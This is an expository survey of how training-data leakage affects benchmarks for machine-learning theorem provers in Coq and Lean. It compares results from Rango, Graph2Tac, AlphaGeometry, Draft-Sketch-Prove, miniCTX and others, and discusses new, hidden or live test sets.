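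| Test set | Theorems | Rango | Tactician | Proverbot9001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoqStoq benchmark | 10,396 | 32.0% | 24.8% | 19.3% |
| Two newer projects | 1,171 | 30.1% | 28.3% | 18.5% |

Rango proved 29% more theorems than Tactician on the benchmark but only 6% more on the two newer projects. Leakage would produce this pattern, but most of the change came from Tactician, which did better on the newer projects than on the older ones. Rango's pass rate fell by about two points, and its lead over Proverbot9001 barely changed, from 66% to 62%. Tactician has no pretraining data that could contain test proofs, so it may have improved because the two newer projects suit a solver that reuses nearby proofs.

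Rango's lead also varied within the benchmark. It proved 39% more theorems than Tactician on CompCert, a verified compiler for C that supplies 6,091 of the theorems, and 17% more on the other 11 projects together. With this much variation between projects, two new projects are too few to reveal a modest effect of leakage. The hardware also differed, since Rango had a GPU and the other two ran on CPUs, as their developers designed them to.

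Graph2Tac, a small model trained only on Coq proofs, roughly matched Rango, which uses a pretrained model. Graph2Tac had trained on most of the benchmark's projects, so Rango's developers could compare the two on only three. Those projects had 496 theorems whose statements matched in the two versions of Coq that the provers needed. Rango proved 276 (55.6%) and Graph2Tac proved 265 (53.4%). Rango alone proved 54 and Graph2Tac alone proved 43, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

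Rango also depended heavily on looking up the project's earlier proofs and lemmas. On a sample of 500 theorems from the benchmark, it proved 30.0%, but a version trained without this ability proved only 18.6%. That is lower than the 24.8% that Tactician proved on the full benchmark without a language model.

Rango's advantage disappeared on theorems that had no published proofs. *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (2025), which introduces the prover AutoRocq, tested several older systems on 1,717 lemmas from public Coq projects and 641 new lemmas that AutoRocq's developers generated from C programs. On the public lemmas, Rango proved 715, while QEDCartographer, which uses reinforcement learning and no pretrained language model, proved about 300. On the new lemmas, Rango, QEDCartographer and Proverbot9001 each proved about 135.

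Leakage could explain this collapse, but the experiment also changed other conditions that could explain it. AutoRocq's developers attribute it to a mismatch with Rango's fine-tuning data. Nearly half of the new lemmas contain more than 100 terms, compared with fewer than 1% of the public ones. Rango may also have lacked the earlier human proofs it usually draws on, because lemmas extracted automatically from a C program don't come with any.

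Much stronger pretrained models do well on the same new lemmas. *ProofCoder* (2026) describes an agent that uses the general model gpt-6-sol to write, check and repair proofs. The agent proved 60.0% of the 200 lemmas with the most terms, at an average cost of about eight cents per lemma. In the AutoRocq evaluation, Proverbot9001 had proved 28.0% of those 200 and Rango 20.0%. The lemmas have been public since the first study, but they have no human-written proofs for a model to memorize.

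*RAIN* (2026) describes another agent of this kind and tests it on more familiar Coq projects. Using the model DeepSeek-v4-flash, RAIN proved 91 of 100 theorems sampled from CoqStoq in a single run. CoqStoq's projects are old and public, so the developers repeated the test on Parcas, whose repository first appeared on May 29, 2026, five weeks after the model's release. RAIN proved 98 of 100 theorems there within ten attempts, and 93.3% of the individual attempts succeeded. OpenCode, a general coding agent without special features for Coq, also proved 98. The developers concede that the model could have learned general proof patterns from other projects, but it is very unlikely to have learned these proofs.

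RAIN allows 30 minutes per attempt, three times as long as the Graph2Tac experiment did, and the test theorems are different. The gap between about 26% and over 90% is still too large for the time limit to explain, and the Parcas result suggests that leakage doesn't explain it either. A from-scratch baseline can still show whether one design learns more than another from the same proofs, but it no longer shows Coq users much about what the best available tools can do.

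### Synthetic training data

Developers could narrow this gap without using web text if they could generate their own theorems and proofs. A from-scratch model would then have far more training data, and its developers would still know exactly what was in it. Rute said that the Graph2Tac team had not explored this.

*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes AlphaGeometry, a system that proves theorems in plane geometry. It combines a language model trained from scratch with a symbolic engine, a conventional program that applies fixed rules of geometry and algebra. The engine can quickly derive everything its rules imply about a given diagram, but it cannot add new points, which many hard problems require. For example, to prove that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, it helps to add the midpoint of the third side.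 AlphaGeometry's language model suggests these additions, which mathematicians call auxiliary constructions.

The developers generated the training data in four steps:

1. A program assembled a random diagram from standard constructions, such as a triangle and its altitudes. It did this nearly a billion times without using any problem written by people.
2. The symbolic engine derived all the facts it could about each diagram.
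3. For each fact, the program traced back through the derivation to find the smallest set of premises that the proof needed. The premises, the fact and the derivation became a theorem with its proof.
4. Some proofs relied on points that weren't needed to state the theorem. The program moved these points from the premises into the proof, where they became examples of auxiliary constructions.

After removing duplicates, the developers had 100 million theorems with proofs. They trained the model on all of them, then fine-tuned it on the 9 million with auxiliary constructions. The model has 151 million parameters and 12 layers. On each problem, AlphaGeometry's engine first derives what it can. If this doesn't solve the problem, the model suggests a new point and the engine tries again, for up to 16 rounds.

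The test was 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad since 2000. The best earlier method solved 10 of them, and the new symbolic engine alone solved 14. The engine solved 15 with auxiliary constructions suggested by GPT-4, 18 with rules written by human experts, and 25 with the small model. It solved 21 when the developers trained the small model on a fifth of the data.

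Trinh and colleagues warn that GPT-4 may have learned public solutions to these problems, so even a better score would not have been comparable with the others. This possible exposure makes the small model's lead more impressive, though the comparison dates from January 2024 and general models have improved greatly since.

The developers could also check their own data for leakage. They rewrote every theorem in a standard form, so that reordered terms could not hide a match. They found none of the 30 test problems, but they did find nearly 20 problems from an older collection of textbook exercises and well-known theorems, which random generation had reproduced by chance. Synthetic data can therefore contain test problems too, but the developers could count them, which nobody could do for GPT-4.

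Plane geometry is unusually well suited to this method. Trinh and colleagues say another field would need a formal implementation of its objects and definitions, a way to sample random premises, a symbolic engine that derives facts from them, and a procedure for tracing each fact back to the premises it depends on. In geometry, the engine usually finishes in seconds, or at most a few minutes. Even so, the system's specialized language can express only 75% of the Olympiad's geometry problems and excludes geometric inequalities. The developers say formal work on combinatorics is still at an early stage, and building a powerful engine for a new field takes deep expertise.

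Such a generator is even further off for most theorems in Coq packages. A proof about a compiler may need induction, and often an intermediate claim that someone has to invent, and no engine can list everything that follows from the compiler's definition. Combining definitions at random would mostly produce statements that are false, trivial or useless. New packages also bring their own definitions, which a generator built in advance would not include, and these are the definitions that the offline solvers handled poorly in the Graph2Tac experiment.

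The method also takes a lot of computing power. The small model itself needed little, but generating its training data took 100,000 CPU workers 72 hours.

Where no symbolic generator exists, developers can use a pretrained language model to write theorems or translate them from informal mathematics. The first DeepSeek-Prover was trained on competition problems translated this way. This method produces plenty of data, but a small model's training set could then include test theorems that the larger model had memorized, even if the small model was never pretrained on web text.

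## The case for using pretrained models and declaring the risk

In Rute's forum thread announcing Graph2Tac, Kaiyu Yang conceded that leakage was a good reason for caution. He still wanted the comparison to include pretrained models, with a note about the risk, because he thought leaving them out would also distort the result.

### Yang's argument and Blaauwbroek's replies

Yang thought that internet-scale pretraining defines large language models more than the transformer design does. He thought RWKV and Mamba, two alternatives to the transformer, were probably closer to large language models than a transformer without pretraining is. Readers therefore learn little about the models people use from a transformer trained from scratch.

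Yang argued that a test without pretraining could be unfair, using the example of recurrent neural networks, an older design. If transformers gain a great deal from pretraining and recurrent networks gain little, such a test removes the transformers' main advantage, which is a real property of the method. Blaauwbroek replied that the advantage might come mainly from having seen similar material, in which case including pretraining makes the comparison unfair.

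A little notation shows how the two objections fit together. Let f(D) be the pass rate a method reaches when trained on data D. Let F be the formal proofs set aside for training, W the web text used in pretraining, and L the part of W that gives away test theorems. The gain from pretraining is then

f(F + W) − f(F) = [f(F + W − L) − f(F)] + [f(F + W) − f(F + W − L)].

The first bracket is the value of broad knowledge and the second is the value of leakage. Yang objects that a from-scratch test discards both. Blaauwbroek objects that a pretrained model's score includes both and doesn't show how large either is. The most useful number would be f(F + W − L), but measuring it requires access to W, a way to find L, and the money to pretrain a model again.

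The warning Yang proposed would let readers discount a score, but they couldn't tell whether to subtract one point or twenty if they knew only that leakage was possible.

A week later Blaauwbroek said that, at a minimum, developers should make their pretraining data public so that anyone can search it, and make a good-faith effort to remove test material. He added that anyone who credits pretraining's success to a large and varied corpus should be able to remove everything remotely suspicious, because if they are right, the model should do almost as well without it. Few developers of large models could make their pretraining data public.

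### The user's view

The strongest practical argument for pretraining is that whatever a prover extracts from public data is useful to someone using the prover. Han, Rute and colleagues made this argument before this exchange, in *Proof Artifact Co-Training for Theorem Proving with Language Models* (2021), about a Lean prover they had also released as a tool for Lean users.

Lean users found the tool valuable, and some described its proofs as "nontrivial" and "clever". More than a third of the proofs the models found were shorter than the human ones in Mathlib. The team checked a small sample of these and contributed 19 improvements to the library. The shorter proofs can't be verbatim copies of Mathlib's proofs, but the models could have adapted them from other text.

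Despite this usefulness, Han and colleagues warned that their results were "of a different nature" from those of provers that learn only from a formal library, and asked that future benchmarks take this into account. The user's argument is a good reason to build pretrained provers but a weaker reason to rank them by their scores on old theorems, because a user's next theorem may not be on the web.

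### What mathematical web text added

Han and colleagues also measured part of what pretraining contributed. They first trained all their models on the text mix used for GPT-3, which consists of web pages, books and Wikipedia. They then trained most of them on WebMath, a collection of mathematical papers, questions and answers from Math StackExchange, and Python code from GitHub. They compared these with the models trained without WebMath.

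After pretraining the models, the team trained them on human proof steps from Lean's libraries and on exercises extracted from the finished proofs, such as filling in a missing piece or guessing a theorem's name. The table gives results for the main model, which had 837 million parameters. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next human tactic in proofs held out of training, so lower is better.

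| Formal training data | Loss with WebMath | Loss without | Pass rate with WebMath | Pass rate without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof steps only | 1.02 | 1.59 | 32.2% | not reported |
| Proof steps and some exercises | 0.93 | 1.02 | 46.0% | 40.4% |
| Proof steps and all exercises | 0.91 | 1.07 | 48.4% | not reported |

Only the middle row has both pass rates. WebMath raised the score by 5.6 points, or about 170 of the 3,071 test theorems. This understates the full value of pretraining, because the model without WebMath had still been trained on a large amount of general web text. The experiment included no model trained on formal proofs alone.

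The gap alone doesn't show whether broad knowledge or leaked proofs caused it, but leaked Lean code probably explains little of it. The team saw the main risk in Common Crawl and WebText2, two collections of web pages. Both models were trained on these pages, so leaked Lean proofs may have raised both scores without widening the gap. The team saw a risk in WebMath only if the filter that selected Python files had failed, because they expected the papers and StackExchange answers to contain at most short references to Mathlib code. Informal proofs are harder to rule out as an explanation, since mathematical papers and StackExchange answers contain many.

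Han and colleagues said it was unclear how WebMath helped. They suggested that training on ordinary prose about circumcenters and circumradii might make it easier for a model to guess that it needs a Lean lemma with a name like `affine.simplex.dist_circumcenter_eq_circumradius`. They also thought the model might be translating simple arguments from prose or from another proof assistant. They found a fair number of documents containing proof commands from the HOL family of proof assistants, which includes Isabelle's main version.

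The extra exercises helped more than WebMath, raising the pass rate from 32.2% to 48.4% using only the formal library. This supports the from-scratch side's view that developers can get much more out of clean data. But WebMath lowered the loss most when the model had only proof steps to learn from, so pretraining seems to have partly made up for a shortage of formal proofs. These results are from 2021, and the largest provers now have hundreds of times as many parameters, so the size of the gain is mainly of historical interest.

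### Discovery or translation?

Researchers disagree about whether L should include informal proofs. *PutnamBench* puts the boundary at the formal proof. It reports finding no proofs of Putnam problems in the main formal libraries, and concludes that the benchmark avoids direct contamination because nobody had yet produced the formal proofs it asks for. It calls training on informal proofs a possible source of "indirect contamination". On Blaauwbroek's view, a model trained on the informal proof is doing a different task from one that has to find the argument.

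Either description can be right, depending on the theorem. Problem B1 from the 1988 Putnam asks for a proof that, for any integers a and b of at least 2, there are positive integers x, y and z with

ab = xy + xz + yz + 1.

The only idea the proof needs is the choice x = a − 1, y = b − 1 and z = 1. GPT-4o's Lean proof makes this choice with one tactic, `use a - 1, b - 1, 1`, and finishes with standard tactics. A model that has memorized the choice from a published solution has almost nothing left to work out. But when COPRA, the step-by-step prover described earlier, proved the same theorem in Coq, it first tried a wrong choice and found the right one only after backtracking. This looks more like search than recall, though a model can also recall a solution imperfectly.

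In other cases the informal argument is the easy part. *Reviving DSP for Advanced Theorem Proving in the Era of Reasoning Models* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of integers a and b with a + √b = 7 + √11. Most readers will see at once that a = 7 and b = 11, but a formal proof has to use the fact that √11 is irrational. Another example is a contest problem whose usual solution relies on the graph of a function. That solution is hard to express in Lean, so remembering it would save a prover little work.

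A pass rate adds these cases together. Some benchmarks also openly supply part of what a prover would otherwise have to discover. About 60% of Putnam problems require an answer as well as a proof, and finding the answer can be most of the difficulty. miniF2F includes the answer in the theorem statement, while *PutnamBench* keeps it separate so that evaluators can withhold it.

### How much an informal proof helps

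The most direct way to find out is to give a prover the informal proof and see how many more theorems it proves. Jiang, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Draft, Sketch, and Prove*, did this with miniF2F in Isabelle. Their method has three steps:

1. **Draft.** A person or a language model writes an informal proof.
2. **Sketch.** Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, turns the draft into an outline in Isabelle's language. The outline states the intermediate claims and leaves gaps where their proofs should be.
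3. **Prove.** Sledgehammer, an Isabelle tool that calls conventional automated provers, tries to fill the gaps, with help from 11 standard tactics.

One problem is to prove that 10a ≤ 28a² + 1 for every real number a. The informal proof starts from (a − 5/28)² ≥ 0, which multiplied by 28 gives 28a² − 10a + 25/28 ≥ 0, and the result follows because 25/28 is less than 1. In the sketch, each of these steps becomes a separate claim for the automated prover. In the standard version, Codex also copies pieces of the informal proof into the sketch as comments next to the matching code.

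The team collected human proofs for all 488 problems and allowed 100 sketches per problem. They also tried drafts by Codex and by Minerva, Google's model for mathematics.

| Draft | Validation half | Test half |
|---|---|---|
| No draft or sketch, automated prover alone | 18.0% | 20.9% |
| No draft, Codex writes the sketch directly | 38.9% | 34.0% |
| Human proof, no comments in the sketch | 37.7% | 36.5% |
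| Human proof, with comments | 42.6% | 39.3% |
| Codex draft, with comments | 40.6% | 35.3% |
| Minerva draft (62 billion parameters), with comments | 43.9% | 37.7% |
| Minerva draft (540 billion parameters), with comments | 42.6% | 38.9% |

On the test half, adding a human proof raised the score from 34.0% to 39.3%, a gain of 13 theorems. Much of the benefit depended on the comments. Over both halves, the system proved 178 theorems with no informal proof, 181 with a human proof but no comments, and 200 with both. The human proof helped mainly when Codex could match it to the code line by line.

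With drafts from the larger Minerva model, the system proved 199 theorems, almost as many as with human proofs. When the team doubled the number of sketches, the system proved 209 theorems with Minerva's drafts and 203 with human proofs. Each problem had only one human proof but 100 different Minerva drafts, and some drafts suited the automated prover better. For example, the system proved the first problem of the 1959 International Mathematical Olympiad with a Minerva draft but not with the human proof.

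Jiang, Welleck and colleagues argued that memorization does not explain these results. OpenAI had collected Codex's training data before June 2021, when miniF2F was not yet public, and Minerva's developers had found no evidence that its abilities came from memorization. The date rules out copying from the formal benchmark but not knowledge of the informal solutions, because the team took 420 of the 488 human proofs from the MATH dataset and a website for competition problems. Even without a draft, the system may therefore have had some knowledge of the proofs, so the figure of 13 theorems may understate how much that knowledge helps.

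*PutnamBench*'s first tests, in 2024, give only indirect evidence because they did not compare results with and without a human proof. GPT-4o's training data may well have included many of the published Putnam solutions. In Isabelle, Draft, Sketch, and Prove with GPT-4o solved four of the 640 problems, and Sledgehammer alone could solve two of those four. Across all languages, the tested methods together proved six problems, all of which have very short informal proofs. GPT-4o could rarely turn any solutions it had memorized into formal proofs. The difficulty of formalization protected the benchmark only for a while, since provers have now solved every problem in it.

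By 2025, Cao and colleagues had rebuilt Draft, Sketch, and Prove in Lean, using newer models that reason at length before they answer. When they gave human proofs to the drafting and sketching models in turn, the proofs no longer improved overall results on miniF2F. The models may have become good enough to solve these problems unaided, or they may already have known the solutions. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because a human proof wouldn't help in either case.

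Informal reasoning still matters greatly on harder problems. *Hilbert* (2025) pairs a general model for informal reasoning with a specialized Lean prover. With the same prover, the system solved 462 of 660 Putnam problems when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did the reasoning, and 88 when OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss-120b did. Gemini may be better at mathematics, may write better Lean outlines, or may have memorized more Putnam solutions. Giving both models the same human solutions would help separate these explanations. If the smaller model then caught up, it had been missing the mathematical ideas rather than the ability to formalize them.

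### When translation is the goal

People who formalize existing mathematics want to translate informal proofs into formal ones. Jiang, Welleck and colleagues designed their experiment with this work in mind. Usually the informal proof is available, but sometimes a textbook leaves it as an exercise or a paper omits it to save space. In both cases, a model trained on thousands of textbooks is useful, and a library such as Mathlib gains a correct proof.

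For this purpose, evaluators could give every prover the same informal proof. A model that had memorized that proof would have much less of an advantage over one that hadn't, although leaked formal proofs would still be a problem. The 488 informal proofs that the team published make this test easy to run on miniF2F.

A formal proof of a theorem does not show that a particular written argument for it is correct. The team examined 50 Minerva drafts that had led to accepted formal proofs and found that 21 were wrong or meaningless. In 13 of these, the automated prover had made little use of the draft, and in the other eight, Codex had corrected or skipped the mistakes. This helps someone who only wants the theorem proved, but an author or referee could wrongly conclude that the written proof was sound.

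When no informal proof exists, as with an open conjecture or a new lemma about a program, a prover has to discover a proof rather than translate one. A high score on old competition problems is weak evidence that it can do this unless the developers can show that recall contributed little to the score.

### What recent prover papers disclose

Developers of recent provers disclose more about the data they chose themselves than about the data in their base models. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* that they reserved the test halves of miniF2F and ProofNet for evaluation. They trained on miniF2F's validation problems and report that a public dataset they used contains variants of ProofNet's validation problems. In the main text, these precautions cover fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The prover starts from DeepSeek-V3, whose pretraining corpus is not public,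 so readers can't check whether it contains the test problems or their solutions.

Even this partial disclosure is useful. The two halves of miniF2F have the same mix of subjects, and DeepSeek's system solved 91.0% of the validation problems, which it had practiced on, and 88.9% of the test problems. Unless the validation half is harder, practicing on the exact statements seems to have helped little. The comparison can't show whether leakage in the pretraining data helped, since informal solutions to both halves were online.

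Ren and colleagues also formalized 15 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests. Their prover solved four of the seven problems from 2024 and two of the eight from 2025. DeepSeek released the base model in December 2024, so its pretraining data could include solutions to the 2024 problems but not the 2025 ones. Leakage could explain the difference, but so could chance, because there are so few problems.

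Provers increasingly learn from other provers, which makes exposure harder to trace. For *Goedel-Prover-V2*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3 models on proofs written by DeepSeek-Prover-V2. They used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to produce the first 50,000 examples for their autoformalization model. If DeepSeek's prover had memorized a proof and reproduced it for a training problem, the new prover could have learned it secondhand. The paper describes each stage, so readers can at least see which models were involved.

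The same team built a new benchmark, MathOlympiadBench, from two public repositories of Lean competition problems. Its problems are not new to a model trained on those repositories. But Lin and colleagues name their sources and show which Olympiad problems volunteers have already proved in Lean, so readers can compare results on problems with and without public formal proofs. This is much closer to what Yang's argument depends on than a general warning would be.

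Kimina-Prover, another 2025 system, makes translation an explicit part of training. According to Ren and colleagues, its developers began with pairs of formal and informal proofs and had general models write the reasoning that connects them. Lin and colleagues list a later version that scored 92.2% on miniF2F with test-time reinforcement learning, in which a prover keeps training while it works on the test problems. They list this version's budget as unknown. The method is legitimate if its developers declare it, but the score is not comparable with that of a prover whose training ended before the test.

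A recent benchmark may still be contaminated. Cao and colleagues say ProverBench, which includes DeepSeek's 15 AIME problems, has little chance of contamination because it is recent. Its formal statements are recent, but 310 of its 325 problems come from textbooks and tutorials, which may be much older.

In the 2026 papers discussed earlier, Moalla and colleagues warn of possible exposure, while RAIN's developers also tested their agent on a project newer than its model. Unlike a warning alone, such a test gives readers evidence about the size of the risk.

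## The case for new, hidden or unsolved test problems

A model cannot have memorized a proof that nobody had written when its training ended. The third response to leakage is therefore to change the test rather than the model. This lets developers keep the benefits of pretraining, and evaluators don't need to see the pretraining corpus.

In the November 2024 forum thread on benchmarks for opaque models, Rute predicted that benchmarks would leak into training data and said their makers needed a plan for it. One existing precaution is the canary string, a unique piece of text that benchmark makers put in their files so that developers can find and remove them. Rute thought canary strings were good but probably not enough. He named three stronger options:

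- new problems, such as this year's competition problems or recent additions to Mathlib, which make a valid test only for a short time
- completely hidden problems, as on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests
- problems with no solution anywhere.

### Meiburg's objection

In Rute's thread, Alex Meiburg objected that Rute was asking for problems that are new and interesting to researchers but that nobody wants to formalize. Meiburg thought that even two of these demands would conflict. If researchers care about a theorem, someone will probably want to formalize it. If a theorem is so new that it has no informal proof, it is either research, which people also want to formalize, or something that few people care about.

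Rute had already exempted temporary benchmarks from his advice against using theorems that people want to formalize, because the makers will retire these benchmarks once the proofs are public. Meiburg's objection is therefore strongest against a fixed public benchmark, which has to meet all the demands for years.

Meiburg's own suggestion, problems with large constants, would suit a fixed benchmark better because its makers could always generate more of them. A model might memorize a general method, however, and Meiburg noted that someone might also add a general formula to Mathlib, which would make the problems very easy.

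*Lean Meets Theoretical Computer Science* (2025) tests a similar idea with generated problems about Turing machines, which are simple abstract computers. Difficulty is set by the number of states in the machine, from one to four, with 50 problems at each setting. With 16 attempts per problem, the largest DeepSeek-Prover-V2 model proved 34 problems at the easiest setting and 25 at the hardest. The small version proved 9, 9, 10 and 10 across the four settings. Its flat scores fit the risk Meiburg described, that a few routine methods might work at every size. Generated problems protect against memorized answers but not memorized methods, and few mathematicians need these theorems.

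### Theorems added after the training data

Han and colleagues, who developed the training method Proof Artifact Co-training, ran an early test on new theorems in 2021. In the five weeks between their last extraction of data from Mathlib and the writing of their paper, the library gained 2,807 theorems. They tested their best model and two simple methods on all of these theorems. One method used only the tactic `refl`, which proves an equation when both sides are the same by definition. The other searched for a proof using a fixed list of tactics.

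| Method | Original test set (3,071 theorems) | Newer theorems (2,807) |
|---|---|---|
| `refl` alone | 1.1% | 11.6% |
| Search with a fixed list of tactics | 9.9% | 21.8% |
| Best model | 48.4% | 37.1% |

The model did worse on the newer theorems while both simple methods did better, so the two sets differ in more than age. New material in a library often comes with routine lemmas about its definitions. For example, someone who defines `double n` as `n + n` may add a lemma stating that `double n = n + n`, which `refl` proves at once. Such lemmas were about ten times as common among the newer theorems as among the older ones.

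The newer theorems that `refl` could prove also make the model's decline look smaller. The model proved 94% of them and about 30% of the other newer theorems, compared with about 48% on the original test set. Excluding the theorems that `refl` could prove therefore widens the gap from 11 points to about 18.

Leaked proofs could have raised the original score, but there are at least two other possible explanations for the drop. Han and colleagues attribute it to definitions and concepts that were new to the model. They also point out that their original test set was a random sample of the library, so a test theorem could appear as a lemma in a later proof that was in the training data. The model could then have learned the theorem's name and uses without seeing its proof. They separately restricted the original test set by date, which keeps the theorems more alike.

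For a Lean user adding to Mathlib in 2021, the 37.1% score on new theorems was still a better guide to the prover's performance than the 48.4% score. Testing on new theorems gives a realistic score even when the test doesn't show why that score is lower.

### miniCTX and its three levels of newness

*miniCTX*, the 2024 benchmark by Hu and colleagues, is a public dataset for this kind of test. It contains 762 theorems from six projects, half for validation and half for testing. The projects include recent additions to Mathlib, two research formalizations, a textbook, and libraries for high-energy physics and scientific computing. Each theorem comes with all the code that precedes it in its file, about 18,700 tokens on average, because a new theorem often depends on definitions a few lines above it.

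Hu and colleagues distinguish three levels of generalization by how much of the material is absent from the model's training data. At the theorem level, the proof is absent, but the training data may include the rest of the file. At the context level, both the proof and the code it depends on are absent. At the project level, everything in the repository is absent.

How much of the test material a model could have seen depends on both the project and the model. A model trained before April 2024 could have seen at most a few of the earliest proofs in the Mathlib part, which date from March 2024 or later, but it probably knows the rest of the library. The project to formalize the prime number theorem began in January 2024, so all of it is new to a model whose training ended in 2023.

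Some parts of the benchmark fit its temporal split less well. Thomas Zhu, one of its creators, gave December 2023 as the cutoff. The project on the Polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, a result about sets with additive structure, began in November 2023, and the team picked many of its theorems at random rather than by date, so a few may be slightly older than the cutoff. The textbook part uses Lean code for *How to Prove It*, whose third edition came out in 2019, so a model could have been trained on the exercises in ordinary prose.

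The main experiment tested GPT-4o and a 1.3-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Coder with and without the preceding code. GPT-4o had eight attempts at writing a whole proof. The DeepSeek-Coder model was fine-tuned on Mathlib and combined with a search. One copy of it was trained to choose tactics from the proof state alone, and another from the proof state and the preceding code.

| Model | miniF2F | miniCTX |
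|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, theorem statement only | 13.5% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o, with preceding code | not tested | 27.1% |
| Small model, proof state only | 32.8% | 19.5% |
| Small model, with preceding code | 33.6% | 35.9% |

Training the small model to read the file raised its score by 16 points on miniCTX and by less than one on miniF2F, whose problems stand alone. Using new definitions matters a great deal to people working on a project, but miniF2F barely measures this ability. A prover that scores high on miniF2F and low on miniCTX may therefore simply be bad at using context, so the difference between the two scores isn't a measure of leakage.

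Much of the benefit came from seeing earlier proofs. In one file, GPT-4o proved 22% of the theorems when it could see the definitions and the statements of earlier lemmas, and 34% when it could also see their proofs. When miniCTX first came out, Blaauwbroek noticed that it resembled Graph2Tac, since both systems succeed by using what appears just before the theorem. In October 2024, Hu and colleagues released an expanded version of miniCTX that added material from other files in the same project and subjects beyond pure mathematics.

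Difficulty varied widely between projects. The small model, when given the preceding code, proved 61% of the physics theorems but under 6% of those in the main part of the Freiman–Ruzsa project, where human proofs average 27 lines. An average over projects therefore depends on which ones the benchmark's makers choose, and replacing old projects with new ones can change the average even if the provers stay the same.

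### How a new test grows old

Hu and colleagues planned to keep ahead of training cutoffs by automatically extracting theorems from new projects. The second version of their benchmark, miniCTX-v2, contains theorems from after November 2024. As of June 2026, they had not updated the public collection since March 2025. Automatic extraction saves much of the work, but someone still has to choose projects, make sure they compile, and rerun the provers for comparison.

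Researchers still use the benchmark. Liu, Yu and He (2026), in *Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving*, tested models on seven projects from miniCTX-v2. With 32 attempts, GPT-5-mini averaged 49.8% and the small DeepSeek-Prover-V2 averaged 51.7%. A search that drew on both models and revised their failed proofs reached 60.7%, with about 21 model calls per theorem. Both models came out after November 2024, so whether the theorems were new to them depends on when their training data ended, which developers don't always disclose.

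Liu and colleagues also tested a version of their system that first tried a few automatic tactics. Those tactics supplied 28% of all the proofs it found, without any call to a language model. As in the 2021 test on Mathlib, a sizable share of new theorems are routine, so a prover's score is more informative when reported with a simple baseline.

The benchmark's newness is more doubtful in another comparison. Klingner, Bladek and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean*, tested 14 models on 50 theorems from miniCTX. Claude Opus 4.7 proved 86% when it could revise each proof up to 32 times using Lean's error messages. The listed theorems all appear to come from Mathlib, where their proofs had been public for more than a year. The paper doesn't discuss training cutoffs, so the model may have recalled some of its proofs from training.

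Models trained for Lean did far worse on these theorems than on miniF2F. Klingner and colleagues suggest that such models may be overfitted to problems that need little context. However, the two Goedel-Prover models gained nothing from extra attempts, apparently because a setting that varies their answers had not taken effect, and the standard prompt used for all the models differed from the one the Goedel models were trained on. The low scores are therefore weak evidence of overfitting, and even weaker evidence of leakage.

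Newer projects try to build maintenance into the benchmark. *Live Lean Triathlon* (Cao, Qiu and colleagues) proposes a test that its makers keep updating, because provers soon reach top scores on fixed ones. *Lean Eval* addresses another of Rute's worries, that Lean keeps changing after a benchmark is released. Its maintainers require every problem statement to compile on two versions of Lean, although their automatic checks don't compare what the statements mean in each. Keeping problems compatible with Lean doesn't stop public ones from entering training data.

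### New projects in Coq

Two of the Coq provers discussed earlier, Rango and RAIN, did about as well on projects newer than their models as on older ones. Hu and colleagues would class these as project-level tests, the strictest of their three levels. RAIN's result is especially strong because its test project appeared after the model's release. That date is public, so the result doesn't depend on the developer's stated training cutoff, which outsiders can't check against the data.

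A single project can still be unusually easy or hard. *A Case Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs in Verification* (Bayazıt, Li and Si, 2025) tested language models on two Coq projects that had both been public for years. One verifies code translated from the programming language Haskell, and the other, Verdi, verifies distributed systems. Preceding code helped the models more in Verdi, and they reproduced the original human proofs less often in the Haskell project. If one of the projects had been new, such differences could have been mistaken for an effect of age. Separating the effect of age from other differences between projects would take many new projects, tested beside old ones of similar difficulty.

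### Competitions as they happen

Competition organizers keep their problems secret until the contest. A developer who freezes the model beforehand and runs it right afterwards has a clean test, at least for the exact problems. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs in Lean. In 2025, Harmonic's Aristotle and ByteDance's Seed-Prover each solved five of the six Olympiad problems with machine-checked proofs. Seed-Prover 1.5 then proved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam competition within nine hours.

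These results are hard to explain as recall of leaked solutions and are good evidence that high scores on older competition problems reflected real ability. They are much less useful for ranking provers. A prover with an even chance of solving each of six problems, independently, will solve five or more about one time in nine. A new set of problems appears only once a year, and the difficulty varies from year to year.

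Test conditions also vary. Rute noted that AlphaProof took up to three days, far longer than people had in mind when they proposed an AI challenge based on the Olympiad. A result that takes several days is not directly comparable to one achieved within the contest's time limit.

Auguste Poiroux, another participant in the thread, proposed an annual competition just for provers. It would have new problems, ideally from a real formalization project, and two leaderboards, one for unlimited computing power and one for a fixed amount. This would remove much of the difficulty of comparing provers, because every entrant would face the same problems at the same time. He acknowledged that it might be hard to organize. Someone would have to find enough unpublished theorems each year, state them correctly in Lean and keep them secret until the event.

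### Hidden problems

Private benchmarks withhold their problems, so they avoid the yearly search for new material. *FormalProofBench* (Ravi, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes 200 private Lean problems at advanced undergraduate and graduate level. Six people with substantial Lean experience wrote the formal statements, and at least one other person reviewed each statement. A model receives the problem in English and in Lean, can search Mathlib and run code, and has 40 turns to submit a proof. In the first results, from March 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 led with 33.5%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with 18.5%.

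Ravi and colleagues argue that the benchmark resists contamination because their Lean formalizations are unlikely to be in training data, but the underlying mathematics is often public. They took the problems from qualifying exams and standard textbooks, and the published examples include exercises from Ravi Vakil's book on algebraic geometry and Amir Dembo's lecture notes on probability. As with PutnamBench, a prover's training data may include an informal proof, which the prover then only has to translate.

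The problem names may even help the model recall its training data. The statement of one published example is called `algebraicGeometry_vakil_ch_11_2_E`, which gives the book, the section and the letter of the exercise. This name is in the Lean code given to the model. At least one hidden problem has a similar name, which points to an exercise in Robin Hartshorne's algebraic geometry textbook. Neutral names would remove this clue with no drawback.

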